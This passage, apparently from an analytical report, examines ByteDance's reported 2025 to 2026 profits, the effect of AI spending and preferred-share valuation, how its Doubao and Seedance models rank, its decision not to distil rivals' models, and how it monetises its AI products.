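The $480 billion valuation calls for some caution. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok owner ByteDance's valuation hits $480bn after share sale (report)* reports that Capital Today paid only about $300 million, and that competition among seven bidders had pushed the price up from a starting valuation of $360 billion. But SoftBank and the American fund manager Fidelity had also each marked up their holdings earlier in 2025, to prices that valued ByteDance above $400 billion.

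ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it. The following estimate assumes that their whole stake consists of preferred shares recorded at fair value, that the company was worth $300 billion at the start of 2025, and that the $42 billion profit excludes any loss on these shares. It ignores options.

| Valuation at the end of 2025 | Loss on preferred shares | Net result after the loss |
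|---|---|---|
| $330 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion profit |
| $360 billion | $36 billion | $6 billion profit |
| $400 billion | $60 billion | $18 billion loss |
| $480 billion | $108 billion | $66 billion loss |

The profit for 2024 needs the same adjustment. A rise in the valuation from $268 billion to $300 billion would have produced a loss of about $19 billion that year, reducing the profit from $33 billion to about $14 billion. If profit then fell 70%, about $4 billion would remain for 2025, which would require a valuation of roughly $363 billion at the end of the year. That is well within the range of prices buyers and shareholders used during 2025.

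The calculation shows that Li's explanation could account for a 70% fall in profit even if the business itself earned more than the year before. It doesn't establish the size of the loss, because some of the investors may hold ordinary shares and ByteDance's accountants may have used a valuation that differs from all of these prices.

It also suggests that the reported result for 2026 could be worse. If ByteDance's accountants value the company at $550 billion at the end of 2026, which was Caixin's figure in March, the loss on preferred shares would be about $112 billion. ByteDance would then report a large net loss however little it spent on AI. If they use the $400 billion from its November buyback offer, the loss would be about $22 billion. Both estimates assume that they valued it at $363 billion at the end of 2025. These swings normally stop when a company lists and its preferred shares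 become ordinary ones, but ByteDance has proposed waiting until as late as 2030.

### What AI spending could have done to profit in 2025

The $42 billion and $9.9 billion figures are for the same company in the same year. Unless one of them is wrong, the same AI costs reduced both, so those costs can't explain the difference of about $32 billion. They would matter only if The Information's sources were mistaken and the business earned less than $9.9 billion.

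Spending on chips can't explain such a large fall in profit. ByteDance spent an estimated 150 billion yuan, or about $22 billion, on AI infrastructure in 2025. Spreading that cost over five years reduces profit by about $4.3 billion a year. If ByteDance bought the equipment evenly through 2025, the average chip was in use for only half the year, and the charge for 2025 was about $2.2 billion. Most of the April reports put the heaviest spending in the second half, which would make the charge even smaller. Even if the company had charged the full $22 billion at once, $10 billion of the difference would remain unexplained.

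ByteDance does deduct some AI costs from profit immediately, including researchers' pay, electricity and rented computing capacity. But to explain the fall in profit, these costs would have had to rise by $32 billion, more than twice the $14.6 billion that ETCentric reports ByteDance spent on all research and development in 2021. In the April accounts, most of that increase would have to come within six months. ByteDance has reportedly paid more than $1 billion a year for OpenAI's models, which is small by comparison.

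The company's total costs provide another check. Revenue grew 29% to $200 billion in 2025, so it was about $155 billion in 2024. Profit in 2024 was $33 billion, which means costs were about $122 billion. For profit to fall to $9.9 billion in 2025, costs would have had to rise by 56%. With a profit of $42 billion, costs rose by about 30%, in line with revenue.

Some commentators have looked for an explanation in the last quarter of 2025. If ByteDance had earned $40 billion by September, as Bloomberg reported, a full-year profit of $9.9 billion would require a loss of about $30 billion in that quarter. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, names the 160 billion yuan plan for 2026 as the main cause of ByteDance's lower profit, but spending in 2026 can't explain the result for 2025.

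Bloomberg's $40 billion doesn't fit The Information's $42 billion easily either, since it leaves only $2 billion for the last quarter. The more likely explanation is that Bloomberg's sources left out some costs that The Information's included, such as part of the pay in shares. A late burst of spending could instead have used up most of that quarter's profit, but The Information's figures for 2026 make this unlikely. Its sources said that profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies $20 billion to $22 billion for the first half of 2025. If Bloomberg's figure used the same measure, ByteDance would have earned at least $18 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in the previous six months, and then only $2 billion in the fourth.

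The half-year figures also allow a rough estimate of what AI spending cost. ByteDance's net profit was 22% to 24% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 19% to 20% in the second. That drop of roughly two to five percentage points is consistent with the fall in operating margin that Li described, although five points would be more than a slight dip. On second-half revenue of about $108 billion, the drop equals between $2 billion and $6 billion of profit. AI spending can't have caused all of it if Li was right about Douyin's slower e-commerce. The net margin for the full year was 21%, the same as in 2024.

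### The first half of 2026

The case for blaming AI, as The Information does, is stronger in 2026. ByteDance's net margin was 16.7% on revenue of $120 billion. It would have earned $6 billion to $9 billion more if its margin had matched that of the first half of 2025.

Depreciation had started to build up by the first half of 2026. If ByteDance's 2025 purchases cost 150 billion yuan and last five years, they reduced profit by about $2.2 billion in that half. Equipment bought during the half would add about $0.7 billion if spending matched the pace of Feng's 200 billion yuan plan. In the first half of 2025, the charge on equipment bought since the start of that year was about $0.5 billion. The increase of about $2.4 billion would account for roughly 30% to 40% of the missing profit.

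The rest must have come from costs that ByteDance expenses immediately. Many of these are probably AI costs too, since the company pays for electricity and rented capacity to serve Doubao's users and for researchers to improve its models. But it hasn't published a breakdown and, as 凤凰网 notes, did not comment on the figures. The Information's sources knew the financial results but may not have been able to measure how much each cause contributed.

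TikTok's American business is another possible cause. A US law required ByteDance to sell the business or face a ban, so in January 2026 a joint venture under mostly non-Chinese ownership took over the security of American users' data. The Standard reports that the venture and higher spending on technology would put pressure on ByteDance's net margin in the short term. Music Business Worldwide cites an earlier Bloomberg report that ByteDance would probably keep about half the profit from TikTok's US operations.

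The effect on ByteDance's margin depends on how it accounts for the venture. If ByteDance still counts the American revenue as its own but passes on half of the profit, its margin falls. For example, if the business earns $2 billion in six months, giving up half would reduce the margin on revenue of $120 billion by about 0.8 percentage points. If ByteDance stops counting some of the revenue, the margin could rise or fall, depending on how profitable that part was. The venture began too late to affect the 2025 result, but anyone who attributes the whole decline in 2026 to AI has to assume that the venture cost ByteDance nothing.

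### Whether Liang's stance justified the decline

Lv connected Liang's January speech with the fall in profit. Liang himself did not, and he had little reason to defend a poor result when he spoke, because Bloomberg's sources had described a record year six weeks earlier.

According to Yang, ByteDance told shareholders that it would increase investment in technology again in 2026 and would also have to spend more on complying with rules abroad. Yang reasonably inferred that margins would stay under pressure, and they did in the first half of the year. But this warning was about 2026, so it doesn't explain why the reported profit fell in 2025.

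The closest thing to a justification came from unnamed people. Lv's source called investment in computing power an important ticket to the "endgame" of AI, and said the fall in profit showed that ByteDance needed to make up for a "computing power deficit". Yang cites analysts who said China's leading internet companies were accepting weaker returns for now to keep up with foreign competitors. Both remarks resemble Liang's strategy, but neither article attributes them to him.

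If Li's account is right, most of the 70% fall in reported profit came from investors raising their estimate of what ByteDance was worth, not from business losses or spending on chips, so it needs no justification. Part of that increase may reflect investors' confidence in the company's AI. Liang's strategy is more responsible for lower profit in 2026, because ByteDance is giving up some profit now for better models later. At the pace of the first half, this could cost more than $10 billion a year.

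## What the spending has bought in model quality

ByteDance's video models stayed among the world's best while it spent heavily on AI, but its language models fell further behind the foreign leaders. In January Liang ranked the company's language models among the best in China and its image and video models among the best in the world, but placed Doubao behind the leading foreign assistants. In August he told staff that the foreign leaders had widened their lead in language models. Independent rankings support his assessment of language models, but in November they placed five models above Seedance, ByteDance's video model.

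Not long before, ByteDance's language models had ranked near the top. In 2025, *LLM Reasoning*, a Hong Kong evaluation in Chinese, put Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking first with 93 points, just ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-5. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, the company's next generation of models ranked sixth for text and third for understanding images on Arena on 16 February 2026. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

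### Doubao 2.1

On 23 June ByteDance released Doubao 2.1, also called Seed2.1, in a stronger Pro version and a cheaper Turbo version. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) presents it as a family of agents for practical work. *豆包2.1 Pro跨越“质变点”，火山引擎推动AI生产落地* (谷, 2026) reports that Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Pro, a software engineering test. Pro also ranked near the top worldwide on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and on MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images.

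杨 (2026) adds in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* that Pro got the highest score on GDPval, a test built from real work tasks, and was in the "first tier" on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks. According to the headline, three of Pro's abilities are level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

All these results are ByteDance's own claims, and a "highest score" depends on which models the company chose to compare. Opus 4.6 wasn't Anthropic's newest model, since Opus 4.8 had come out at the end of May, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. But Opus 4.6 was still a strong model to compare against, as Arena's voters still ranked it well above 4.8 in November. The result on Agents' Last Exam may be the most informative, because the test was too new for developers to have tuned their models to it.

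At the launch, ByteDance also showed Pro designing part of a chip at register-transfer level, which means writing code that describes how data moves through the circuits. The model wrote the code and got it through simulation, testing and synthesis checks in nearly 18 hours, with nine rounds of revision.

谷 concludes that AI completed an engineering job independently. This is a generous reading of one demonstration chosen by the seller, since 谷 gives neither the size of the design nor the number of failed attempts. Still, finishing an 18-hour job is a better sign of a useful agent than answering exam questions, because small errors accumulate over a long task.

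The clearest advantage was price. Pro cost 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan, or about $4.50, per million output tokens. Volcano Engine said Pro cost nearly 80% less to use overall than Opus 4.6, according to 财经网's *豆包大模型2.1发布，Seedance 2.5将于7月上线* (2026). That is plausible because IT之家 lists Opus 4.6 at $5 for input and $25 for output. ByteDance also launched a version called Seed-Evolving, which it planned to update two to four times a month, so its best available model may have improved considerably since June.

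### Where the language models rank

Arena scores models on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, voters should prefer its answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 13 points means winning 52% of comparisons, and a lead of 39 means winning 56%. The weekly summaries by IT之家 show how the best Chinese models compared with the leader:

| Week in 2026 | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap |
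|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | Claude Fable 5 (1509) | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, 5th (1496) | 13 |
| 9 to 15 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1526) | Moonshot's Kimi K3, 20th (1487) | 39 |
| 23 to 29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) | Kimi K3, 22nd (1488) | 39 |

In the overall ranking, the summaries name Chinese models from Alibaba, the start-up Moonshot and, in mid-November, Zhipu, but none from ByteDance. A Seed model may have ranked lower, or it may have been missing because Arena lists a model only once it has enough votes. Unless ByteDance's newest model was missing, the company had lost the place near the top that it held in February.

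The gap is wider on difficult work. In October the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 32. No ByteDance model appears in the announcement.

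Those three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters for others to run, although Moonshot had not yet released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader under the previous version of the index, and some of the gap's increase to 12 points must come from the change of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on one of the index's nine tests, which covers work at a computer's command line, but it scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, against Astra's 63%.

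Someone asking Doubao everyday questions might therefore hardly notice that the best American models are better, but a company that wants an agent to finish a long programming or research job would notice the difference much more.

### Video and images

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it makes clips with sound that last up to 30 seconds, and users can extend them in further rounds. Users can also supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, and change a scene at a chosen moment. In November the company added a "flash" version. 杨 (2026), in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*, reports that it is twice as fast and costs about 34% less.

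Arena's voters ranked Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth for video in the week of 9 to 15 November. IT之家 put Chinese models in the top five in the headline of its summary, but the summary's own text contradicts this. Seedance 2.5 did no better than the older version in Arena's short blind comparisons, though these may not show improvements in editing or in consistency over a long film.

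ByteDance's image models have slipped somewhat in ranking. Seedream 5.0 Pro was sixth in early August, and its successor, Seedream 5.5, entered at 11th in late November, still the highest place for a Chinese model. In ByteDance's own tests, the share of usable images for film and office work more than doubled from the previous version, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动发布豆包图像模型Seedream 5.5*.

Liang's January claim that the image and video models were among the best in the world therefore still holds. His stronger claim in August, that Seedance was state of the art, may have been right then but doesn't fit the November ranking. ByteDance may soon have another chance to lead, since TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reports that the next version is expected within weeks.

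Use by professionals is another sign of quality. In August Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, told staff that people used Seedance much more on weekdays than at weekends, which he took to mean that most of them were using it for work. He said video generation had been more of a toy before Seedance 2.0.

### The August admission

Liang and Tan made these remarks on 6 August at ByteDance's second all-staff meeting of the year; the company normally holds one. According to 钛媒体, Liang said that Doubao remained competitive in the consumer market, but that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened. He said ByteDance would keep developing its own models, work on the basics and accept being behind for a while.

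Tan said the company could reach the first tier in the long run without taking shortcuts. Liang added that the most important thing was not to let the pressure distort how the team worked.

The admission is credible because Liang had an incentive to play down the gap. But he didn't say how large it was, and he compared ByteDance only with foreign developers. In the week before he spoke, Arena ranked one Alibaba model fifth and another 22nd, with Kimi K3 13th. ByteDance seems to have been behind two Chinese rivals as well.

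The admission also changed the timetable. In January Liang had said it was most important for ByteDance's models to reach the front of the industry, but by August he was asking staff to be patient about getting there.

### Why Seed does not distil

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, would have been the obvious way to catch up. The developer needs only a large set of those answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. Because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and failed experiments, the developer can improve its own model quickly and cheaply.

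In July, Zhang told Seed not to rely on distillation, which he thought would get in the way of real technical breakthroughs. According to 陈 and 阳, he said that real ability required "long-termism and delayed gratification" rather than using other people's results to gain a short-term place on the leaderboards.

The Information reported a different reason, TikTok's exposure in the United States. American developers generally forbid competitors to train models on their outputs, and a company with a large American business has more to lose from being accused of doing so. Liang was apparently referring to this report on 6 August when he told staff that an outside account of ByteDance giving in to external pressure was "a wild guess". He said the real reason was that the company wanted the team to delay gratification and build a sound technical base, which would be crucial to achieving artificial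 general intelligence (AGI).

Liang's denial doesn't settle the matter, because he was unlikely to tell thousands of employees that the company feared Washington, even if it did. The two motives are also compatible, since a policy that protects TikTok may be good for research too.

Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for post-training, gave the fullest technical explanation in December, at a ceremony for ByteDance's scholarship winners. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) describes it as the first systematic account of Seed's thinking that its management had given outsiders. Zhu said Seed had discussed distillation internally and recognised it as the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but decided against it for two reasons.

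Zhu expects distillation to become less useful because models will do more of their reasoning in latent space, meaning in the numbers inside the network instead of in words. That would make the reasoning a rival can collect stranger and harder to read.

The other reason, which Zhu considered more important, was that distillation hides mistakes. Suppose a team changes how it pre-trains a model and then adds several trillion tokens of distilled text in post-training. The finished model improves a lot, but the team can't tell whether its own change helped or hurt. After several generations, the team has good models but little idea how to make a better one without a rival to copy.

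This is a good argument for keeping distilled text out of research experiments, but a weaker one for never using it in a product. A company could train one model without distilled text to measure progress and sell another trained with it. That would take more compute and divide the team's attention, but ByteDance already sells several versions of its models.

Zhu said ByteDance wasn't certain of reaching the front, and could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious harm if its own research fell behind.

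### Why the gap widened

According to the full text published by 财联社, Zhu said the underlying logic of large language models is trading computation for intelligence. This is Liang's formula applied to Seed's main task. More compute probably improved ByteDance's models, as Zhu said their pre-training loss had fallen fairly quickly in 2026, but the company could still have fallen behind if its rivals improved faster. ByteDance doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between video and language, so the success of its video model, Seedance, can't show that the same spending failed in language.

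A late start explains part of the gap. Zhu said frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic were already betting on longer reasoning in the second half of 2024. They then progressed faster in coding than Seed had expected. The chips ByteDance bought in 2026 also came too late to help much with a model released in June. But lack of time doesn't explain why ByteDance lost ground after February, or why Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023, overtook it.

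Seed seems to have had plenty of ideas. In late 2024 it proposed Hyper-Connections, a way of passing more information between a network's layers, and reported that the method made some models learn 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model. In 2025 Seed published Ouro, a group of small models that run the same layers several times to do more computation with each parameter. 邓 and 张 cite reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. If those reports are right, Seed's difficulty was turning a good idea into a large model before others did.

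Data may have been a bigger weakness than model design. Zhu cited industry estimates that the frontier labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies, and that models generated at least half of those tokens. He said producing 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion and discarding 90% of them. Since training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating one, generating the 1,000 trillion would take about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on all 200 trillion.

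Doubao's models processed 1,000 trillion tokens every six days in June, so ByteDance could handle the volume. But the chips processing those tokens were serving customers, and a model that can write good training data is probably larger than the average model customers use. ByteDance also refuses to distil other companies' models, so it has to generate the data with its own weaker ones.

The shortage of advanced chips makes this harder. In August, ByteDance was reportedly discussing a model with 5 trillion parameters. If the model used 200 billion parameters for each token and trained on 100 trillion tokens, the run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The 10,000 H200s that reached ByteDance that month would need nearly nine months to train it, assuming each is three times as fast as a MegaScale chip.

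ByteDance has other chips, including those it rents abroad. It pre-trained Seed-OSS, a model it published in 2025, on Chinese chips, and Zhu hopes to train larger models on the next generation of them. Yicai cites analysts at CITIC Securities who expect Chinese chips to meet more of the demand from large models in 2027 but say the chips still perform worse than advanced foreign hardware. Chip limits are a good explanation for the gap between Chinese and American developers, but they can't explain why ByteDance fell behind Alibaba and Moonshot, which work under the same export controls.

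Staff losses could explain some of that. According to an April headline on DoNews' *字节Seed* page, more than 70 people had left Seed in about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. If they were all permanent employees, that was nearly a quarter of the 2025 total. Seven leading researchers had left by November 2025, some for Meta and Apple.

Zhou Chang, who had come from Alibaba for more compute, has also left. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* attributes Zhou's departure to a dispute over technical direction, and says that Zeng Yan, who had led pre-training for Seedance, rose at the same time. But Zhou left after the gap had widened, and he led work on models that handle images and video, where ByteDance did well. The departures probably slowed Seed down, but there is little evidence that they hurt its language models more than its video models.

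The decision not to distil is the explanation that best suits ByteDance, because it makes the lag look like a choice. It could explain why Chinese rivals moved ahead if they were distilling and Seed wasn't. But Zhang gave his instruction in late July, so it can't have caused the gap Liang described, which had widened during the first half of the year. An earlier decision by Seed might have, but Zhu didn't date the internal discussion.

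ByteDance's refusal to distil can't be the main reason the American leaders are ahead, since they have no stronger model to copy. Data and chips are more likely to explain that lead. Staff losses, slower execution and perhaps distillation could explain why ByteDance trails Alibaba and Moonshot, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour any one cause.

Seed's next model should help separate these explanations. Zhu said it would be significantly larger, because small models do well on everyday tasks but reach their limits on rare and difficult ones. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes the preparations, including four new departments in the foundation-model team. If the model closes much of the gap without distilled data, lack of scale was probably the main problem. If it doesn't, ByteDance will find it harder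 to argue that patience and more compute are enough.

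## How better models are meant to bring users and revenue

Liang's formula goes from compute to intelligence to creativity and experience, but it leaves out how a better experience brings in money. In the recommendation business, people who liked their feed watched more of it and saw more advertisements. Doubao has no comparable source of income, and most people use it for free. By July 2026 ByteDance's AI sales were running at about $4 billion a year, but roughly half of that came from Seedance and very little from the Doubao app.

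### Doubao's users

Fortune put Doubao at 157 million monthly users in 2025, already the most of any AI app in China. In March 2026 Caixin reported 227 million. By June the research firm QuestMobile counted 382.3 million, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen had 167.2 million that month, DeepSeek 130 million and Tencent's Yuanbao 49.8 million. These counts cover only the Chinese market, so they exclude Dola. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) also gives the 382 million figure, probably from the same count.

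Doubao leads in users even though Alibaba and Moonshot have had better-ranked language models, so its lead probably owes more to ByteDance's other apps than to model quality. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) reports that Doubao passed 100 million daily users with less marketing spending than any earlier ByteDance product that reached that number, partly because Douyin and the news app Toutiao sent people to it. A start-up with a better model would have to pay to reach those people.

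ByteDance did spend on promotion in February 2026, when Doubao was the exclusive AI partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show. *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (Lv, 2026) reports that Doubao peaked at 145 million daily users, about twice Qwen's peak. It also reports that traffic at all the big companies faded almost as fast as it had come and that few of the new users stayed. QuestMobile's June figure suggests that Doubao did better. But a monthly count includes anyone who opens the app once, so it can rise without many more people using the app daily.

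People use Doubao to ask questions, search, and make images and videos. TechNode credits the image and video features with much of the app's growth. In June ByteDance added a mode for multi-step tasks, which runs on Doubao 2.1. The published figures don't show how much Doubao is used for each purpose. The split affects ByteDance's costs because making a video takes much more computing than answering a question.

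### What the app costs and earns

In the first half of 2026 Doubao took in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on shopping, while its computing could cost tens of millions a day. 陈 and 阳 cite LatePost for both figures. According to GMT8 Press, someone estimated the cost in May using Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on its models, and people's usage habits. This is an outside estimate, and any error in the assumed margin would affect it directly.

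If the cost is 30 million yuan a day, that is about 900 million a month, or 2.4 yuan per monthly user. Shopping commissions would have to grow at least thirtyfold to cover it.

ByteDance began charging for a professional version of Doubao in June, at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month. About 13 million subscribers on the cheapest plan, or 3.5% of monthly users, would bring in 900 million yuan a month. In practice, ByteDance would need more subscribers, because people who pay for an assistant tend to use it more and give it harder work.

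Doubao Work, an agent for offices, followed on 25 August. It breaks an assignment into steps, works across a company's documents, calendars and meeting notes in Lark, and can operate a computer if the user allows it. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* reports that new users got a 30-day free trial and that ByteDance had not said what it would charge afterwards. Doubao led among consumers, but Tencent's WorkBuddy was already the most-used tool of this kind in China, with 21 million visits in June.

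### Tokens and market share

MaaS, the second channel Liang named, earns money by the token. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reports that ByteDance's models handled 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion in June 2026, the company's latest figure. Fortune, Zhang Xinyue (2025), TechNode and CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) give figures for the months between, and 李's newspaper gives April's.

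| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion |
| September 2025 | Over 30 trillion |
| December 2025 | Over 50 trillion |
| Late March 2026 | Over 100 trillion |
| Early April 2026 | Over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion |

Use more than tripled from December to June, and Tan said in June that there was no sign of growth slowing. It may have slowed a little, since use rose more than 60% in under two months before early April, then 50% between early April and late June. KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race* (2026) dates the 50% rise from the end of 2025, which doesn't fit the other figures.

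Volcano Engine also leads the Chinese market for models sold through public clouds. The research firm IDC puts its share at 49.5%, 上海证券报 reports, up from 46.4% in an earlier IDC study cited by Zhang Xinyue. The share measures tokens, so it doesn't show which company earns the most. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) puts the market total for 2025 at 1,944 trillion tokens. Volcano Engine's share of that is about 962 trillion, or 2.6 trillion a day.

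The sales IDC counted were probably about a tenth of the tokens ByteDance's models processed in 2025, as their daily volume rose from 12.7 trillion tokens in March to more than 50 trillion in December. Most of the rest presumably came from the Doubao app, ByteDance's other products and its own staff. The growth in tokens is therefore a much better guide to how much computing ByteDance needs than to how much it sells.

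The same caution applies to national figures. China's daily use passed 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance's 180 trillion would be about 36% of that. But IDC's total for 2025 averages only 5.3 trillion a day, and the market can hardly have grown a hundredfold in a few months, so the national figure must include a lot of use that isn't bought from public clouds.

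### What 180 trillion tokens could earn

Doubao 2.1 Pro's list prices are 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. Input that the system has recently processed costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens, because the system can reuse its earlier work. This discount matters a great deal for agents, which reread the whole history of a job at every step.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. In total it reads 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A 100-step job reads 10.1 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens, and most of the additional tokens sell at the lowest price.

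For coding and agent work, Volcano Engine puts the average price at 1.96 yuan per million tokens, according to 张, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. A mix of 89% reused input, 10% new input and 1% output would give almost exactly that price. If customers paid it for every token ByteDance's models processed in June, the company would earn:

180 trillion ÷ 1 million × 1.96 yuan = 353 million yuan a day

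The 353 million yuan a day comes to about 129 billion yuan, or $19 billion, a year. That figure is a maximum only at this average price, because ordinary chat reuses less input and would cost more per token at Pro's prices. ByteDance's own estimate is $4 billion a year, about a fifth as much. That implies average income of roughly 0.4 yuan per million tokens, and perhaps half that without Seedance.

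Free use of the Doubao app probably accounts for most of the difference. ByteDance also sells models cheaper than Pro, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. Its own employees are heavy users too. 陈 and 阳 report that staff have no fixed limit on the company's AI tools, and 凤凰网科技 reports that internal token use grew more than tenfold in half a year. This internal use may make staff more productive, but it brings in no revenue.

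ByteDance has also kept its prices low. In 2024 Volcano Engine was among the first companies in China to cut prices sharply. Tan told KrASIA that the models "were only worth that much at the time" and that better ones can sell for more. Volcano Engine was probably also trying to win customers, since it entered the cloud business late and low prices are a common way to attract them. Pro's low price suggests that it was still doing this in June 2026.

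Tan says he prices a model by its value to the customer, who should gain at least two or three times the cost of switching. His example is an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan per second to film and costs a few yuan with Seedance. The customer keeps nearly all of that saving. A model can therefore create a lot of value while its seller earns little, especially if rivals offer something similar.

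### Seedance as the test case

Seedance is the best evidence that a better model can bring in revenue. Tan told KrASIA that it accounts for more than half of MaaS sales and does almost half of its business outside China. GMT8 Press puts Seedance's sales at $2 billion a year, or more than 1 billion yuan a month.

These sales came quickly once ByteDance had one of the world's best video models, even though the company held back business access for about two months while it worked on copyright protection. ByteDance's language models sell less than Seedance and trail those of its rivals, although Tan considers language models the larger market in the long run. He has said that a developer that has truly caught up will see it in its recurring revenue. By that standard, ByteDance had caught up in video but not in language by mid-2026.

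GMT8 Press adds that Seedance's revenue almost covers Doubao's computing costs. This comparison overstates how much Seedance can contribute, because Seedance has to pay for its own chips. If it kept, say, 40% of its revenue after paying for them, monthly sales of 1 billion yuan would leave 400 million towards Doubao's 900 million in computing costs.

### Rearranging the company

When an employee asked in August what he had meant by narrowing ByteDance's range of businesses, Liang said the company had sold or separated some businesses outside its core. The largest recent example is the game developer Moonton, which Savvy Games Group of Saudi Arabia agreed to buy, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026).

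Liang summed up the approach in three principles, which 钛媒体 reports as 高度优先，粗主干，优化长期. The first, roughly "height first", means choosing work that ByteDance can do better than others and that is therefore more efficient for society. The second, "thick trunk", means focusing on a few large, closely related businesses that also help others grow. Douyin does this for online shopping and local services, and Liang hopes Doubao will play a similar role. The third, optimising for the long term, means that in AI the company should believe in AGI and keep developing its own models.

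Doubao has enough users to be a main product that supports other businesses, but so far it does little of that. Douyin could support a shopping business because it was already making money from its users' attention, while Doubao still depends on Douyin's profits.

The July reorganisation followed the same idea. Zhao Qi, who ran Doubao, took over a combined Doubao and Lark product team, and Lark's head, Xie Xin, now reports to him. Lark's engineers joined Flow, ByteDance's division for AI apps, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026). Lark's marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine in a new Creativity Service Platform under Tan. Previously, a company that wanted both office software and AI models had to deal with two ByteDance sales teams, each with its own targets. In August Lv reported that the teams behind the coding tool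 TRAE and the agent-building platform Coze would also move into Doubao.

Liang explained the merger to Lark's customers on 15 September. He said that collaboration is one of the most basic needs of any organisation, and that each major shift in computing since the PC has changed how software meets it. Once agents are good enough to use, he said, the agent, the model and the place where people work must fit closely together. Yicai reports that he therefore promised more resources for the enterprise market.

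The argument makes sense for the product. An agent can't prepare a budget meeting if it can't see the budget or the calendar, and Lark holds both for its customers. More than 90% of Lark's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products, though this doesn't show how many new customers there were or how much they use them. The reorganisation does less to address the weakness in language models. It also put the head of a consumer app in charge of office software, where, as 陈 and 阳 point out, customers want a tool that does the work without mistakes more than a pleasant companion.

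The change also shifted the strategy's emphasis toward business customers. In January, the assistant app was the main near-term goal and business customers were the second priority. GMT8 Press relays a report that ByteDance began moving resources from consumer products to business ones soon after senior executives visited Anthropic. Whether or not the visit influenced that decision, Doubao's costs gave the company reason enough to look for paying customers.

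### Management's case and the sceptics'

According to 凤凰网科技, management told staff at the August meeting that it saw great potential in the market for large models and was not worried about the economic return, but that "revenue is still important". Tan has been stricter about his own business, telling KrASIA that Volcano Engine puts gross margin before scale and that revenue from tokens is the most important measure in MaaS. The two positions are compatible if management is willing to lose money on Doubao but not on sales to companies.

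Lv argues against this confidence. Mobile app companies could spend money to attract users and earn it back from advertising because serving one more user cost almost nothing. With AI, each additional user requires more computing and doesn't make the service much more valuable to other users. Tencent's accounts show that five new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, to 75.6 billion.

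Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the Chinese AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese firms are not yet fully used to paying for software subscriptions and buy to cut costs, not to experiment. Tan agrees that China's software industry is relatively weak, which makes it harder for ordinary companies to use models directly, but he sees this as a chance to skip a stage. Seedance's foreign sales are a more convincing answer to Zhang's concern, because they don't depend on Chinese buying habits.

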